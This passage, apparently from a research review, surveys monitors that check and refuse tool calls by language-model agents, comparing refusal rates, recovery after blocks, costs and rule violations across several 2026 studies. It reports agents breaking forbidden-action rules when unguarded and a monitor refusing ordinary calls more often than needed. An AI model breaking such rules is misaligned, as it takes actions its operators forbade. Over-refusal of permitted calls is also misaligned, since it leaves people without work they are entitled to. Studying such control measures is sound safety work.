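The monitor refused an average of 2.4 calls per mission with the hidden instruction and 4.6 without it, so in this test it interfered more with ordinary missions. The trial shows that the monitor works on calls written by a language model. Twelve missions with one small model cannot show how often a larger model would get into trouble or how well it would recover.

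Research on customer-service agents gives some idea of how often agents can still complete a task after a monitor blocks an action. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two mid-sized models on airline and retail tasks, with a language model checking each action. After a block, the agents succeeded in about 21% of cases on the simpler tasks and in almost none on the complex retail ones, far below the scripted planner's perfect record. The agents with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost, though some of the extra tokens went to a separate planning step.

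A refusal can also help an agent complete a task, as FORGE's refusals sometimes did. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, placed four simple checks in front of an airline agent whose tools would carry out forbidden changes without an error message. The checks raised the share of successful tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, because a forbidden cancellation already counted as a failure. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, which was right in all 161 refusals, while the baggage check was right in only 2 of 42. On one task the agent repeatedly met the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

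Agents recover better if the refusal tells them what to do next. In *MENTOR*, an agent that tries to book too early learns which rule it broke and which call to make first. On retail tasks, the share that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 21% to 40%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose only from 23% to 26%. Anand and colleagues found that agents kept repeating the refused call when a system only blocked it.

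*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a complete plan, which a language model writes and a theorem prover checks against the rules before the agent calls any tool. A monitor still checks each call, since the agent may stray from the plan, and after a refusal the agent can return to it. On 207 tasks with four models, the system allowed no violations of its rules. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56.0% under the best rival system, but the cost per task was more than twice as high.

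On a set of long office and file-handling tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer with *Soteria* (9.3%) than with no safeguard (16.3%), though it broke a rule in most of the tasks it completed without one. The count of zero violations is based on the same formal rules that the monitor enforces, and He and colleagues corrected some of those rules while they reviewed the results. The count would miss violations of any rule that they had mistranslated or left out.

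A verified plan would suit the evacuation agent, which has few options and explicit rules. The agent could find out before take-off that the fastest hospital is not permitted to receive the record, and ask for authority while the aircraft is being loaded. The plan would not have changed the outcome of the 60 abandoned missions, in which no lawful facility was within reach and only a person with the power to approve another facility could have helped.
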